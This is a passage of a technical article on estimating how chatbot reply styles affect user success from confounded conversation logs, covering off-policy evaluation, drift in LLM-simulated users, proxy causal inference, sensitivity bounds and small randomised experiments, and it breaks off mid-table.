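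A factor that lasts through the conversation can cause errors even when the old bot ignored it. Suppose the old bot tossed a coin before each of two replies to choose between answering directly and asking a question. After a direct answer, urgent users write "getting closer" and exploratory users write "no change". After a question, these responses are reversed. The conversation succeeds only if an urgent user writes "getting closer" and the second reply is a direct answer. If the bot always answered directly, all the urgent users, who make up 50% of users, would succeed.

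An outcome model that uses only the latest message would predict 25%. In the log, half of the people who wrote "getting closer" are urgent, so a direct answer at that point seems to work half the time. Half of all users write "getting closer" after a direct answer, so the model's prediction is half of 50%. Including the first reply in the model corrects the error, because everyone who wrote "getting closer" after a direct answer is urgent. Xu and colleagues' formula would give the same error if the state were only the latest message, even with the coin toss as a perfect instrument.

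Kausik and colleagues prove that this kind of error can grow in proportion to the length of the conversation. Their result applies to fitted Q-evaluation that uses only the current state, and it holds even with unlimited data and an old policy that ignored the hidden factor. For a chatbot with a complete log, the remedy is to use the full input at every turn, including earlier messages.

If the old bot did respond to a lasting factor that the log omits, even the full conversation is not enough to identify the new policy's value in general, as *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022) notes. The help company is in this position without its memory notes.

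There is an exception when the hidden factor stays exactly the same throughout. Kausik and colleagues show that an analyst can sometimes group the logged sequences by how they unfold and estimate the new policy's value within each group. In a simulation of sepsis treatment, their method did much better than methods that ignored the hidden factor. It requires each sequence to contain enough information to identify its group. A two-reply help-desk chat probably contains too little, but a customer's conversations over several months might contain enough if the relevant trait stayed constant.

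Papers define "memoryless" differently. Kausik and colleagues use it for a factor that is drawn anew at every step. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also counts a fixed personal trait, such as a patient's attitude to risk, as memoryless if earlier actions don't change it. An analyst has to check which definition a method uses before applying it to users whose intent lasts across turns.

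### A health coach with seven users

*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (Ozolcer and Bae, 2025) applied off-policy evaluation to a chatbot that seven students used over several days. The chatbot analysed data from their wearable devices and could run code, search the web or send emails. The students rated 280 of its 350 replies from one to five stars.

Ozolcer and Bae assumed that the underlying language model stayed the same and evaluated two choices at each turn instead of exact texts: which tool to use, if any, and whether to be concise or detailed. This keeps the weights manageable.

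They didn't have the chatbot's true propensities, so they trained classifiers to predict its choices from features of the conversation and the user. On average, the predicted probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by about 16 percentage points for the choice of tool and 5 points for style. As with replay frequencies, these errors matter most when a choice is rare.

They capped the weights at 50, which affected at most 0.29% of turns. This low share is weak evidence of good overlap, because a classifier that doesn't capture the reason for a choice also fails to detect how unlikely that choice was.

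Their main comparison was between policies that always or never use a tool:

| | Never use a tool | Always use a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tool results and engagement | 0.328 | 0.229 |
| User satisfaction | −0.623 | −0.654 |
| Combined score | 0.044 | 0.304 |

Always using a tool had the best combined score of the four policies Ozolcer and Bae tested, though it did worse than never using one on both separate measures. The combined score weights the measures differently for users with high and low health literacy, and they warn that the columns in their results are not additive. The ranking therefore depends on how they combined the measures. The 95% intervals for these two policies' combined scores also overlap (−0.045 to 0.198 and 0.001 to 0.524).

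They also found that a policy that does well on average can harm some users. Always using a tool lowered estimated satisfaction by 1.436 standardised units among people with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities. But they divided seven people into four groups, so at least one group had no more than one member. The result is a reason to look for such differences in a larger study, though seven people are too few to estimate how common they are.

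Ozolcer and Bae treat each turn as a separate decision and say they don't claim an unbiased estimate of a policy's long-run value. Their estimates use the conversation up to each turn as the old policy produced it, so they can't show whether using a tool every time would change what users asked later or make them stop using the coach. Ratings fell from 4.36 in the first five turns to 4.12 after the fifteenth, so later turns may matter.

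### Simulated users

A second language model can play the user and respond to whatever the new bot writes, which a log can't do. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two bots may in effect talk to different people even when the developer gives both the same simulated user, so the comparison may be less controlled than it looks.

They give the example of a simulated 30-year-old man who talks to two health coaches. If the coach discusses exercise in technical terms, the model playing the man may start to write like a serious athlete. If the coach speaks more generally, the model may write like someone less active. The model's instructions don't mention the man's fitness, so it infers this from the conversation. A real man would start with the same fitness whichever coach he talked to.

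This drift can bias a comparison as much as hidden intent does in a log. Suppose the help company simulates users with a failed export without specifying whether they are urgent. The simulator reproduces the success rates of each type of user perfectly, but 70% of the simulated users act as urgent users with a bot that answers directly, and only 30% do with a bot that asks questions. The success rates will then be 59% and 61%, so direct answers will look 2 points worse instead of 10 points better.

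Lin and colleagues detect drift with a negative control, a question whose answer the bot can't have changed. The help company could ask each simulated user whether they already had a deadline when they opened the chat. If the answers differ between the bots by more than chance would produce, the simulated users have drifted. Lin and colleagues measure the difference by adding up the absolute differences in each answer's share and halving the total. In the example this is (0.4 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.4, where 0 would mean no difference. Small samples give a positive value even without drift, so the company needs to know how large a difference chance alone would produce.

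The check depends on the choice of question. Asking simulated users about their favourite colour might reveal no difference even if their urgency had changed completely. Lin and colleagues found evidence of drift in several major families of language models.

To reduce this bias, they ask the simulated users about a relevant trait under both conditions, pool the answers with equal weight, and draw each user's trait from the pool. They then add the trait to the user's description and repeat the simulation with both bots. In the example, half of the users would be urgent with either bot, and the effect would again be +10. In their tests, adding traits relevant to the comparison substantially reduced the bias, while less relevant traits helped inconsistently and sometimes made it worse. The method makes the two groups more alike, but it doesn't guarantee that they resemble the company's real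 users. In the example, the pool contains the right share of urgent users only because the numbers are symmetrical.

Even without drift, simulated people may react more or less strongly than real ones. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, work out when an analyst can correct for this using a sample with both human and simulated outcomes. The analyst estimates how the human outcome depends on the simulated outcome and the user's recorded characteristics, then applies that relationship to a larger simulation.

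Suppose simulated users succeed 80% of the time when the chatbot answers directly and 60% when it asks questions. In a pilot, real users succeed 75% of the time when their simulated counterparts succeed and 25% when their counterparts fail. The corrected success rates are 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 25% = 65% for direct answers and 0.6 × 75% + 0.4 × 25% = 55% for questions. The simulation exaggerated the effect by a factor of two, showing a gap of 20 percentage points instead of 10.

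This requires two assumptions. Surrogacy means that once the analyst knows the simulated outcome and the user's characteristics, knowing which bot the user had gives no further information about the human outcome. It fails if direct answers help real people in a way that the simulated outcome doesn't reflect, perhaps by leaving them time to check the file before a meeting. Comparability means the relationship between simulated and human outcomes is the same in the pilot and in the larger simulation.

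Random variation in the simulated outcomes makes the surrogacy assumption harder to satisfy and tends to shrink the estimated effect. Persson and colleagues recommend running the simulation several times for each user and averaging the results. Averaging doesn't help if the simulator leaves out whatever makes one chatbot better than another for real users.

In a test on an archive of headline experiments from the media site Upworthy, the raw simulated outcomes recovered only 39% of the effect on human readers. A flexible correction that used human outcomes from the same kind of experiment closed the gap. A company with a very different chatbot would have to assume that a relationship learned from its old bots still holds, and it can't check this without outcomes from people who have used the new one.

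## Using proxies and bounds when no instrument is valid

Suppose the help company has no usable instrument because it never tested a different prompt and didn't record when its servers were overloaded. It may still have data about its users from outside the chat, such as what they clicked before they opened it. A proxy is a recorded variable that carries information about a user's hidden intent, and two suitable proxies can be enough to estimate the effect of a reply. Without two such proxies, the company can still calculate a range for the effect, though the range may be too wide to show whether direct answers help or harm.

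### Two signs of urgency

The company's servers record whether each user clicked the export button repeatedly before opening the chat, and whether the user dismissed a product tour that day. Among urgent users, 70% clicked repeatedly and 60% dismissed the tour. Among exploratory users, 20% clicked repeatedly and 10% dismissed the tour. The bot read neither record. The analyst doesn't know who was urgent, and sees only this:

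| Reply | Dismissed the tour? | Users | Clicked repeatedly | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | Yes | 250 | 68% | 51.2% |
| Direct answer | No | 250 | 52% | 60.8% |
| Clarifying question | Yes | 100 | 50% | 52% |
| Clarifying question | No | 400 | 25% | 67% |

Comparing users with the same clicks and the same choice about the tour doesn't recover the true effect of +10 percentage points. It gives −1.6, which is closer than the raw −8 but still has the wrong sign. Even among users who clicked repeatedly and dismissed the tour, 99% of those who got a direct answer are urgent, compared with 84% of those who got a question. *A proxy-based approach for unmeasured confounding in electronic health records research* (2025) makes the same point about medical data, that adjusting for a proxy doesn't recover the effect.

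A better method uses the tour to estimate how repeated clicking and success vary together. Among users who got a direct answer, the share who clicked repeatedly was 16 points lower for those who kept the tour than for those who dismissed it, and the share who succeeded was 9.6 points higher. Both differences arise because fewer of the users who kept the tour were urgent; dismissing the tour caused neither. So when a change in the mix of users lowers the share who click repeatedly by 1 point, it raises the share who succeed by 0.6 points.

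Across all 1,000 users, 45% clicked repeatedly, which is 7 points below the 52% in the table's second row. Each one-point fall in clicking goes with a 0.6-point rise in success, so if everyone had got a direct answer, success would have been 60.8 + 7 × 0.6 = 65%. The rate is the same among users who got a question, where a 25-point fall in clicking goes with a 15-point rise in success. Adjusting their clicking rate from 50% to 45% gives a success rate of 52 + 5 × 0.6 = 55%. The difference between 65% and 55% is +10 points, which is the true effect.

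Miao, Geng and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2016), in *Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder*, proved that this works in general. For two yes-or-no proxies, their formula for the success rate if everyone got a given reply is

[(p − p₀)s₁ + (p₁ − p)s₀] / (p₁ − p₀).

Here p is the share of all users who clicked repeatedly. Among users who got that reply and dismissed the tour, p₁ is the share who clicked repeatedly and s₁ is the share who succeeded. The shares p₀ and s₀ are defined the same way for users who got that reply and kept the tour. The analyst doesn't need to know how often urgent users click. This approach is called proximal causal inference.

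With 1,000 conversations, this estimate's margin of error is about 13 points either way, roughly twice that of the raw difference. The margin grows quickly as the proxies get weaker, because p₁ − p₀ moves closer to zero.

### What the proxies have to satisfy

The method relies on four conditions:

- Among users with the same intent, clicking is unrelated to the reply they got.
- Among users with the same intent and the same reply, dismissing the tour is unrelated to success.
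- Among users with the same intent, clicking and dismissing the tour are unrelated to each other.
- Both proxies carry enough information about intent, a condition called completeness.

The two proxies have different roles. Clicking may affect success directly, and the tour may affect the reply, but not the other way round.

Each condition could fail here. If the tour explains how exports work, people who dismiss it may do worse because they missed the explanation. If dismissing it lowers success by 5 points for everyone, the estimated effect is +16 instead of +10. Some people are also impatient by temperament and might click repeatedly and dismiss tours whether or not they have a deadline, so the two proxies would be related for a reason other than urgency.

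Completeness limits how complex hidden intent can be. Miao and colleagues' formula requires each proxy to have at least as many categories as the hidden variable, so two yes-or-no proxies aren't enough if there are three types of user. *Bias Formulas for Violations of Proximal Identification Assumptions* (2022) therefore recommends measuring many characteristics in advance. This helps with completeness, but each extra proxy still has to meet the other conditions, which can't be verified from the log.

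Miao and colleagues also offer a test with weaker requirements for one of the proxies. If the reply had no effect, all four rows of the table would lie on a single line relating clicks to success. They lie on two lines instead. If half the users clicked repeatedly, success would be 62% after a direct answer and 52% after a question. With three types of user, the test would still work with a yes-or-no record of the tour, as long as the measure of clicking had three levels.

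One proxy can be enough if the company knows its error rates. Suppose a survey of a random sample of users shows that 70% of urgent users and 20% of exploratory users click repeatedly. In the log, 60% of users who got a direct answer clicked repeatedly, so (60 − 20) / (70 − 20) = 80% of them must be urgent. The same arithmetic gives the success rate of each type. Both calculations assume that the error rates don't depend on the reply or the outcome.

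### Proxies read from text

Many companies have more text about their users than click records. Chen, Bhattacharya and Keith (2024), in *Proximal Causal Inference with Text Data*, worked out how to get proxies from text. Their example compares two kinds of drug for stroke patients. An irregular heartbeat affects both the doctor's choice of drug and the outcome, but it isn't in the structured records. They take two separate texts about each patient, written before the treatment, ask a different language model about each one whether the patient probably has the condition, and use the two answers as the proxies.

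The two proxies have to come from separate pieces of text because chance features of a single text would affect both. In a simulation with a true effect of 1.3, their method gave estimates of 1.30 with one model and 1.34 with two when the pieces of text were separate. When both proxies came from the same text, the estimates were 1.43 and 1.41, and the confidence intervals did not contain the true value. In the help company's case, if two proxies always agreed, Miao and colleagues' formula would reduce to ordinary adjustment for one of them. With the tour as that proxy, the estimate would be −4.3 points.

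Chen, Bhattacharya and Keith then used real hospital notes and diagnoses, but simulated the treatments and outcomes so that they knew the true effect. The method worked well with some pairs of notes, such as heart-scan reports and nursing notes. Estimates were more biased when a single model produced both proxies, possibly because its predictions tended to be similar whatever the note contained.

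They suggest using the odds ratio to check how strongly the two proxies are related before relying on them. The ratio is 1 if the proxies are unrelated. A value near 1 suggests that at least one proxy contains little information about the confounder, while a very high value suggests that the proxies share something besides the confounder. In one rejected pair, some patients had lung cancer, which influenced both notes. With a limit of 2, the check accepted the settings with low bias and rejected the others. But the limit is a judgement. The clicks and the tour have an odds ratio of 3.1, so a limit of 2 would reject two proxies that meet every condition.

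Chen, Bhattacharya and Keith assume that the text is only a record and doesn't influence the treatment. That may be true of hospital notes, but a chatbot's reply is the treatment here, and it depends on the user's message.

Suppose users of the help bot write their own messages, and the analyst replaces the click record with a label for whether the message is curt. 70% of urgent users and 20% of exploratory ones write curt messages, the same rates as for the clicks. Suppose also that the bot is 20 points more likely to answer a curt message directly, whatever the user's urgency, but each type of user still gets the same overall share of direct answers as before. The proxy calculation now gives +29 points instead of +10. The odds-ratio check can't detect the error, because curt messages have the same relationship to the tour as the clicks did.

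The message is part of the complete input, so it belongs among the things to adjust for. But a label computed from the message is the same for all users who sent that message, so it can't serve as a proxy when the analyst compares only those users. The label could instead take the tour's role, since the tour may influence the reply. The message would then have to be unrelated to success except through intent and the reply, which is doubtful because the message also describes how hard the problem is.

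The best candidates are therefore texts that the bot never read, such as an email to the sales team that morning and a comment in a separate feedback form. The company also has to check that the memory notes didn't summarise these texts.

### Confounders imputed by a language model

If the company has no such text, it could use a language model to guess the missing variable. *Mitigating Hidden Confounding by Progressive Confounder Imputation via Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a method for this called ProCI. The language model suggests a confounder that might be missing from the recorded variables. For a job-training programme, it suggested access to childcare, a criminal record and employment history. The model then estimates a probability distribution for each person's value of the confounder, and ProCI draws a value from that distribution. ProCI repeats these steps until the treatment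 passes a test of independence from the potential outcomes.

The paper tested ProCI with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 on two standard datasets, adding the imputed variables to five existing estimators. On held-out people, the error in the estimated average effect fell in 13 of 20 comparisons and rose in 7. One estimator's error on the job-training data fell from 0.147 to 0.066 with DeepSeek-R1 but rose to 0.322 with GPT-4o. In another test, the researchers hid up to six recorded variables, and the estimates degraded less with ProCI than without it. The language models' training data may have included descriptions of these well-known datasets, an advantage that wouldn't apply to a company's own users.

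A more basic problem is that the language model's guess of each person's value contains no new information about that person, because it is based only on their recorded characteristics, treatment and outcome. The guess can add only general knowledge, such as that people with deadlines tend to fail more often. General knowledge can't distinguish the help company from the coin-tossing company, because their logs are identical, even though the coin-tossing company's true effect is −8.

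Using the outcome to guess what a user wanted can also create bias. Suppose the language model labels every user who failed as urgent and every user who succeeded as exploratory. The success rate is then 0% among users labeled urgent and 100% among users labeled exploratory, whichever reply they got, so the estimated effect within each label is zero regardless of the true effect.

ProCI's test of independence doesn't protect against this, because each person has only one observed outcome and the language model supplies the other. If the model incorrectly predicts how urgent users respond to questions, that error can make the test pass. The suggested variables are more useful as a list of what the company might start to record.

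### Proxies over several turns

A user's hidden intent can change during a conversation, for instance when a colleague sends them a working file. Statisticians describe such cases as partially observable decision processes, in which the log contains only imperfect observations of a hidden state at each step. *A Minimax Learning Approach to Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) studies how to evaluate a new policy in this setting when the data are confounded. *An Introduction to Proximal Causal Learning* (2020) also extends the proxy method to treatments that vary over time.

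Observations from different times are natural proxies for the hidden state. An earlier observation could play the role of the tour, and the current one could play the role of the clicks. This is plausible for a doctor who examines a patient in person, if the analyst has test results that the doctor didn't see.

In a chat, however, the observations are mostly the user's messages, and the bot reads the current message before it replies, which breaks the same condition that the curt messages broke. The company would need a signal at each turn that the bot doesn't read, such as whether the user has gone back to the export page. A click after the first reply may also be a response to that reply, so the analyst could use it as a proxy only when studying later replies.

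### Bounds without any assumptions

Without suitable proxies, the company can still work out which effects are compatible with its log. Of the 500 users who got a direct answer, 280 succeeded. Nobody knows how the other 500 would have done with one. If all 1,000 users had received a direct answer, the success rate would therefore have been between 28%, if all of the other 500 had failed, and 78%, if all of them had succeeded.

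After a clarifying question, 320 of 500 users succeeded, so the success rate could be anywhere from 32% to 82%. The effect of a direct answer therefore lies between 28 − 82 = −54 points and 78 − 32 = +46 points.

The economist Charles Manski described these no-assumption bounds in 1990. They contain the true +10, but for a yes-or-no outcome they are always 100 points wide, so they always include zero. To learn more, the analyst has to assume something about the users' missing outcomes.

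### Limiting how far intent can change the reply

The marginal sensitivity model, which Tan introduced in 2006, limits how strongly hidden intent can influence the choice of reply. The odds of a direct answer are the chance of getting one divided by the chance of getting a question. The model assumes that learning a user's hidden intent would multiply or divide these odds by at most a factor Λ (lambda):

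1/Λ ≤ odds(direct | logged information, hidden intent) / odds(direct | logged information) ≤ Λ.

In the help company's log, half of the users got each reply, so the odds are 1. The true odds are 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 for urgent users and 0.2 / 0.8 = 1/4 for exploratory ones. Both differ from 1 by a factor of 4, so the true factor is 4, though the analyst doesn't know this.

Suppose the analyst assumes a factor of 2. Then for every user who succeeded after a direct answer, the question group contains between 0.5 and 2 users who would have succeeded with one, and the same range applies to failures. The log has 280 successes and 220 failures after direct answers, so if the question group had received direct answers, at least 140 of its 500 members would have succeeded and at least 110 would have failed. At most 390 would therefore have succeeded. Adding the 280 observed successes gives a success rate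 between 42% and 67% if all 1,000 users had received direct answers.

For clarifying questions, the same steps start from 320 successes and 180 failures. They add between 160 and 410 successes, which gives a success rate between 48% and 73%. The effect is therefore between 42 − 73 = −31 and 67 − 48 = +19 percentage points.

| Factor | Possible chance of a direct answer | Range for the effect, in points |
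|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | −8 |
| 1.22 | 45% to 55% | −16 to 0 |
| 2 | 33% to 67% | −31 to +19 |
| 4 | 20% to 80% | −43 to +33 |
| No limit | 0% to 100% | −54 to +46 |

The row for 1.22 (exactly 11/9) shows that a little confounding is enough to leave the sign of the effect uncertain. Given the 220 failures after a direct answer, at least 180 users in the question group would have failed with a direct answer, so at most 280 + 320 = 600 users would succeed if everyone got one. Given the 180 failures after a question, at most 220 users in the direct-answer group would have failed with a question, so at least 320 + 280 = 600 would succeed if everyone got a question. The effect could therefore be zero, despite the raw difference of −8, if some users had a 55% chance of a direct answer and others had a 45% chance.

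Dorn, Guo and Kallus (2021), in *Doubly-Valid/Doubly-Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Inference with Unmeasured Confounding*, give a general formula for yes-or-no outcomes. If a share μ of the users who got a reply succeeded, the share who would have succeeded with it in the other group is between

max{μ/Λ, 1 − Λ(1 − μ)} and min{Λμ, 1 − (1 − μ)/Λ}.

An analyst can apply this to each group of users who share the same recorded characteristics, then average the results across groups. Dorn and colleagues' estimator needs a model of success and a model of the reply. With enough data, its bounds are valid if either model is right, though they may be too wide.

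Some older methods also give ranges wider than necessary. *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing* (Dorn and Guo, 2021) traces this to propensities that contradict the data. For example, these methods allow a propensity of two-thirds for everyone in a recorded group, even when the data show that half of that group got the treatment. An analyst who uses such bounds could conclude that a result is fragile when it isn't. The paper also shows that the range narrows when recorded variables predict the outcome well, so developers have a reason to store such variables even if they didn't influence the reply.

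The range covers the worst case, in which hidden intent separates the users who would succeed from those who would fail as sharply as the factor permits. Urgency in the example lowers success by only 30 points, so the actual bias of 18 points is much smaller than a factor of 4 would allow. With 1,000 conversations and a factor of 2, sampling error adds about 4.5 points at each end of the range. A million conversations would remove that error but leave the rest of the range just as wide.

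An analyst who knows more about outcomes than about the bot can set limits on the outcomes instead. *Simple yet Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Any Contrast Under Unmeasured Confounding* (2024) bounds the effect using the lowest and highest success rates that any type of user could have. If the company is sure that every type succeeds between 40% and 80% of the time after either reply, the effect is between −24 and +16 percentage points, however strongly intent influenced the bot. Limits of 0% and 100% give the no-assumption bounds.

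### Choosing the factor

Analysts can't estimate from the log how much hidden intent changes the odds of a direct answer, so they often use a recorded variable as a benchmark. Suppose business accounts get direct answers 60% of the time and free accounts 40%. Their odds are 1.5 and 0.67, compared with 1 overall, so account type changes the odds by a factor of 1.5. If the analyst believes that hidden intent changes the odds by no more than this factor, the effect is between −23 and +8 points.

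That range misses the true effect of +10, because the memory note influenced the bot much more than the account type did. This is a general risk with chatbots, because developers give them memory notes to help them adapt to users. The analyst has no reason to assume that the information missing from the log influenced the bot less than the logged information did.

The company can get a better figure by storing the notes for a few days, which in the example would give the true factor of 4. It could also use those new conversations to estimate the effect directly, so the factor is mainly useful for old logs or for outcomes that take months to appear. Applying the factor to old logs also requires that the old bot used its notes in the same way as the current one.

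The limit has to hold for every user, and a single note that reads "never ask me questions" could raise the odds of a direct answer a hundredfold. If a bot always answers urgent users directly, no finite factor is large enough, and the company is left with the range from −54 to +46.

### Bounds over several turns

The bounds widen further when the company evaluates a new policy over whole conversations. In the earlier example with two replies, 340 of 1,000 users got two direct answers, and 176 of them succeeded. If the bot always answered directly, the success rate could be anywhere from 17.6% to 83.6%, compared with 28% to 78% with one reply. With ten replies, about 5% of users would get only direct answers, and the range would be about 95 percentage points wide.

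Limiting the factor at each turn may not keep the total bias small. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020) show in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* that a small amount of confounding at every decision can cause a bias that grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

Suppose the bot answers urgent users directly 55% of the time and exploratory users 45% of the time, as in the table's mild confounding case. If it always answered directly, 50% of urgent and 80% of exploratory users would succeed, or 65% overall. With one reply, users who got a direct answer succeed 63.5% of the time, which is 1.5 points too low. With ten replies, an urgent user is (55/45)¹⁰ = 7.4 times as likely as an exploratory one to get only direct answers. The users who get only direct answers are therefore 88% urgent and succeed about 54% of the time, which is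 11 points too low.

Namkoong and colleagues get useful bounds by assuming that hidden factors influenced only one decision. This assumption could suit a help desk where the first reply depends on the memory note but users then explain what they need, so later replies depend mostly on logged text. The assumption fails if the note stays in the bot's input and keeps influencing its replies.

In *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, Kallus and Zhou apply the odds limit at every step. Like Xu and colleagues, they rely on states that recur, which is a problem for long conversations. They also require the hidden factor to be memoryless, though their definition of memoryless can include a fixed trait.

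In *Causal Eligibility Traces for Confounding Robust Off-Policy Evaluation*, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) derive bounds that remain valid even without overlap. They extend Bellman's equation, which expresses the value of a situation as the immediate reward plus the expected value of what comes next, to give upper and lower bounds on that value. Their algorithms update these bounds from logged sequences without a model of how users respond. This makes the bounds easier to calculate for long conversations, but they may still be too wide to choose between two bots.

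### Checking for confounding with a negative control

Before using any of these methods, the company can look for signs of confounding with a negative control, as Lin and colleagues did for drift in simulated users. The company would check in the log whether users who got different replies also differ in something that hidden intent probably affects but the reply can't.

*A Selective Review of Negative Control Methods in Epidemiology* (Shi, Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2020) describes a study of flu vaccination in elderly people. Vaccinated people had an 18% lower risk of going to hospital with flu after the flu season, when there is little flu for a vaccine to prevent. They also had a 17% lower risk of going to hospital with an injury. A flu vaccine doesn't prevent injuries, so the vaccinated people were probably generally more careful about their health.

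The help company can use the repeated clicks for this purpose because they happened before the chat. Among users who got a direct answer, 60% had clicked repeatedly, compared with 30% of those who got a question. The bot didn't read the clicks, so something else must be related to both the clicks and the reply.

A control can also be an exposure that shouldn't affect the outcome. The unsent reply in the earlier check for hidden confounding is an example, since no user saw it. Air-pollution researchers use future pollution, which can't affect present health. The chatbot equivalent, its reply to the same user a week later, would be a poor control because a failed export may change what the user writes next time, and so the next reply, even without confounding.

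Shi and colleagues advise choosing a control that shares the source of confounding and isn't too rare. If clicking had been unrelated to urgency, the two groups would have clicked equally often, and the company might have wrongly taken this as a sign that the comparison was unbiased. A difference in clicking can also arise without bias. For example, the bot might give more direct answers to people on laptops, who also click more. This would bias the comparison only if laptop users succeed more or less often than other users.

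To correct the bias, the analyst must convert the 30-point gap in clicking into points of success, because urgency affects clicks and success by different amounts and in opposite directions. The tour provides the scale, −0.6 points of success per point of clicking, so the bias is 30 × (−0.6) = −18 and the effect is −8 + 18 = +10. This is the two-proxy calculation in another form. With only one control, the analyst would have to assume the scale, for example by using each user's success with an earlier problem and assuming that urgency had the same influence then. That assumption can fail because a user who is in a hurry today may not have been in a hurry last month.

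A negative control can also rule out small values of Λ. Of the users who clicked repeatedly, 300 got a direct answer and 150 got a question, so their odds of getting a direct answer were 2. Since the bot didn't read the clicks, some type of user must have had odds at least that high. Among those who also dismissed the tour, 170 got a direct answer and 50 got a question. If the bot didn't read that record either, Λ is at least 3.4, and the range for the effect is at least as wide as −40 to +30 points.

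## Adding a small randomised experiment

Without assumptions about hidden intent, the help company's log only narrows the effect of a direct answer to between −54 and +46 percentage points. If the company chose the reply by coin toss for about 750 users, so that neither urgency nor the missing memory notes could influence the choice, it would probably detect the true effect of +10 points.

### How many users each design needs

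An experiment's power is the chance that it detects an effect of a given size. Analysts often aim for 80% power and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no effect. To detect a difference between success rates of 65% and 55% with this power, the company needs 376 users per group. If it randomises the system prompt instead, and the new prompt changes only 30% of replies, the success rate rises by 3 percentage points rather than 10. The company then needs about 4,200 users per group, because cutting the effect to 30% of its size multiplies the required number by about 1/0.3², or 11.

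The methods that use the bot's own randomness fall in between:

| Design | Conversations needed in total | What the company needs |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss chooses the reply | 750 | Permission to override the bot |
| Weighting by replay frequency | 1,100 | Complete inputs and the same model |
| One extra draw per message | 2,350 | A second reply to the same complete input |
| Random system prompt | 8,400 | A prompt that changes only the kind of reply |

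Smaller effects require large samples to detect with any of these designs. Detecting an effect of 5 points would take about 1,500 users per group, even with the coin toss.

In the example, half of users get a direct answer and 60% of all users succeed, with or without the coin toss. In a real deployment, the coin toss might override some of the bot's good decisions, which is a reason to keep the experiment small.

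### When users choose their own model

Jin and Syrgkanis study a service whose users choose which model answers them. They combine three sources of data:

- A large log records the models that users chose, the replies and the outcomes.
- A small experiment assigns models at random and records the same outcomes.
- Replay shows what each model would have written in response to the stored inputs.

Suppose the help company's bot has no memory, and users choose between a brisk model and a careful one. The brisk model answers directly 80% of the time and the careful one 20%, whoever is asking. Urgent users choose the brisk model 80% of the time and exploratory users 20%. In the log, 54% of users succeed with the brisk model and 66% with the careful one, so the brisk model looks 12 percentage points worse.

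In the experiment, a user's urgency affects neither which model they get nor which reply. Users succeed 65% of the time after a direct answer and 55% after a question. Replay shows that the brisk model answers directly 80% of the time and the careful model 20%. The brisk model's actual success rate is therefore 0.8 × 65% + 0.2 × 55% = 63%, which is 6 points higher than the careful model's 57%.

In general, let r(x, m) be the average outcome in the experiment when users with input x get reply m. Then

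value of model a for input x = average of r(x, m) over the replies m that model a writes to x.

Jin and Syrgkanis prove this under five assumptions:

- A1: The experiment assigns models at random.
- A2: Replay produces replies as often as the deployed model would, and only replies that could have occurred in the experiment.
- A3: The log and the experiment measure the same outcome, and a given reply affects a given user in the same way in the log, in the experiment and after the company switches models.
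- A4: Among users with the same input and model, the reply is unrelated to hidden intent.
- A5: The inputs in the experiment are representative of the ones the company cares about.

They also assume that the model affects the outcome only through its reply. This assumption could fail if users see the model's name and trust one model more than another.

In the proof, A1 and A4 together make hidden intent unrelated to the reply in the experiment, so r(x, m) is an unbiased score for each reply. By A3, the same scores apply after the company gives everyone one model. A2 lets the analyst average the scores over replayed replies to get the model's value for one input, and A5 lets the analyst average those values over inputs. The proof doesn't use the log, so the log's confounding can't bias the result. The log can only make the estimates of r(x, m) more precise.

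Random assignment alone is enough to compare the models in the experiment without bias, although Jin and Syrgkanis say that identification requires both the experiment and replay. The company could compare the success rates of users assigned to each model. Detecting the 6-point difference this way would take about 2,100 users in total. With replay it would take about 750, because each outcome after a direct answer provides information about both models, whichever one wrote the answer.

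They also say that identification is impossible without the experiment, however large the log. That claim is too strong under their own assumptions if the log records which model replied and both models can give each kind of reply. Among people who chose the brisk model, 56% succeed after a direct answer and 46% after a question. Among those who chose the careful model, the rates are 74% and 64%. Half of users chose each model, so averaging the two groups gives the correct rates, 65% and 55%. The computer scientist Judea Pearl called this kind of calculation front-door adjustment. It is much harder when replies are compared by their exact text instead of by kind, because two models rarely write the same reply.

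### Why the theorem covers only one reply

A4 limits the theorem to a single reply from a model without hidden memory. In a longer conversation, the model also responds to users' later messages, which depend on hidden intent and which replay can't produce.

A memory note missing from the logs breaks A4 at the first reply. If both models read the note, they will still give direct answers mostly to urgent users, so the scores for each kind of reply will be confounded even though users were randomly assigned to models. Comparing the average success of users assigned to each model would still be valid, including over whole conversations. To learn the effect of the reply itself, the company should randomise the reply.

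### Six ways to combine the log and the experiment

Jin and Syrgkanis tested six estimators, four of which use both datasets. One of these four is CVCI, which Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) propose in *Cross-Validated Causal Inference*. CVCI fits one prediction model to both datasets and chooses how much weight to give the log by checking predictions against held-out experimental outcomes.

The main test used 48 news articles and 20 summarisation systems. A language model scored each system's summary of each article on faithfulness, coverage, clarity and conciseness. Four simulated types of user gave these qualities different weights. The estimators recommended a system for unseen articles. Regret is the gap between the recommended system's score and the best system's score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

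There were 48 settings, which combined six strengths of confounding, two log sizes, two experiment sizes and two scoring rules. Excess regret is the average percentage by which an estimator's regret exceeded that of the best estimator in each setting:

| Estimator | How it uses the log | Average rank | Excess regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVCI | Pools it with the experiment | 2.04 | 4.8% |
| Log only | Uses nothing else | 2.83 | 7.9% |
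| Experiment only | Doesn't use it | 2.90 | 8.8% |
| Grounded | Predicts outcomes from it, then corrects them with the experiment | 3.21 | 7.9% |
| CVCI-Residual | Predicts outcomes from it, then fits a correction to both datasets | 4.40 | 24.0% |
| Representation-EXP | Learns a summary of each reply from it, then predicts outcomes from the experiment | 5.62 | 77.6% |

With the simpler scoring rule, the three best-ranked estimators had this average regret:

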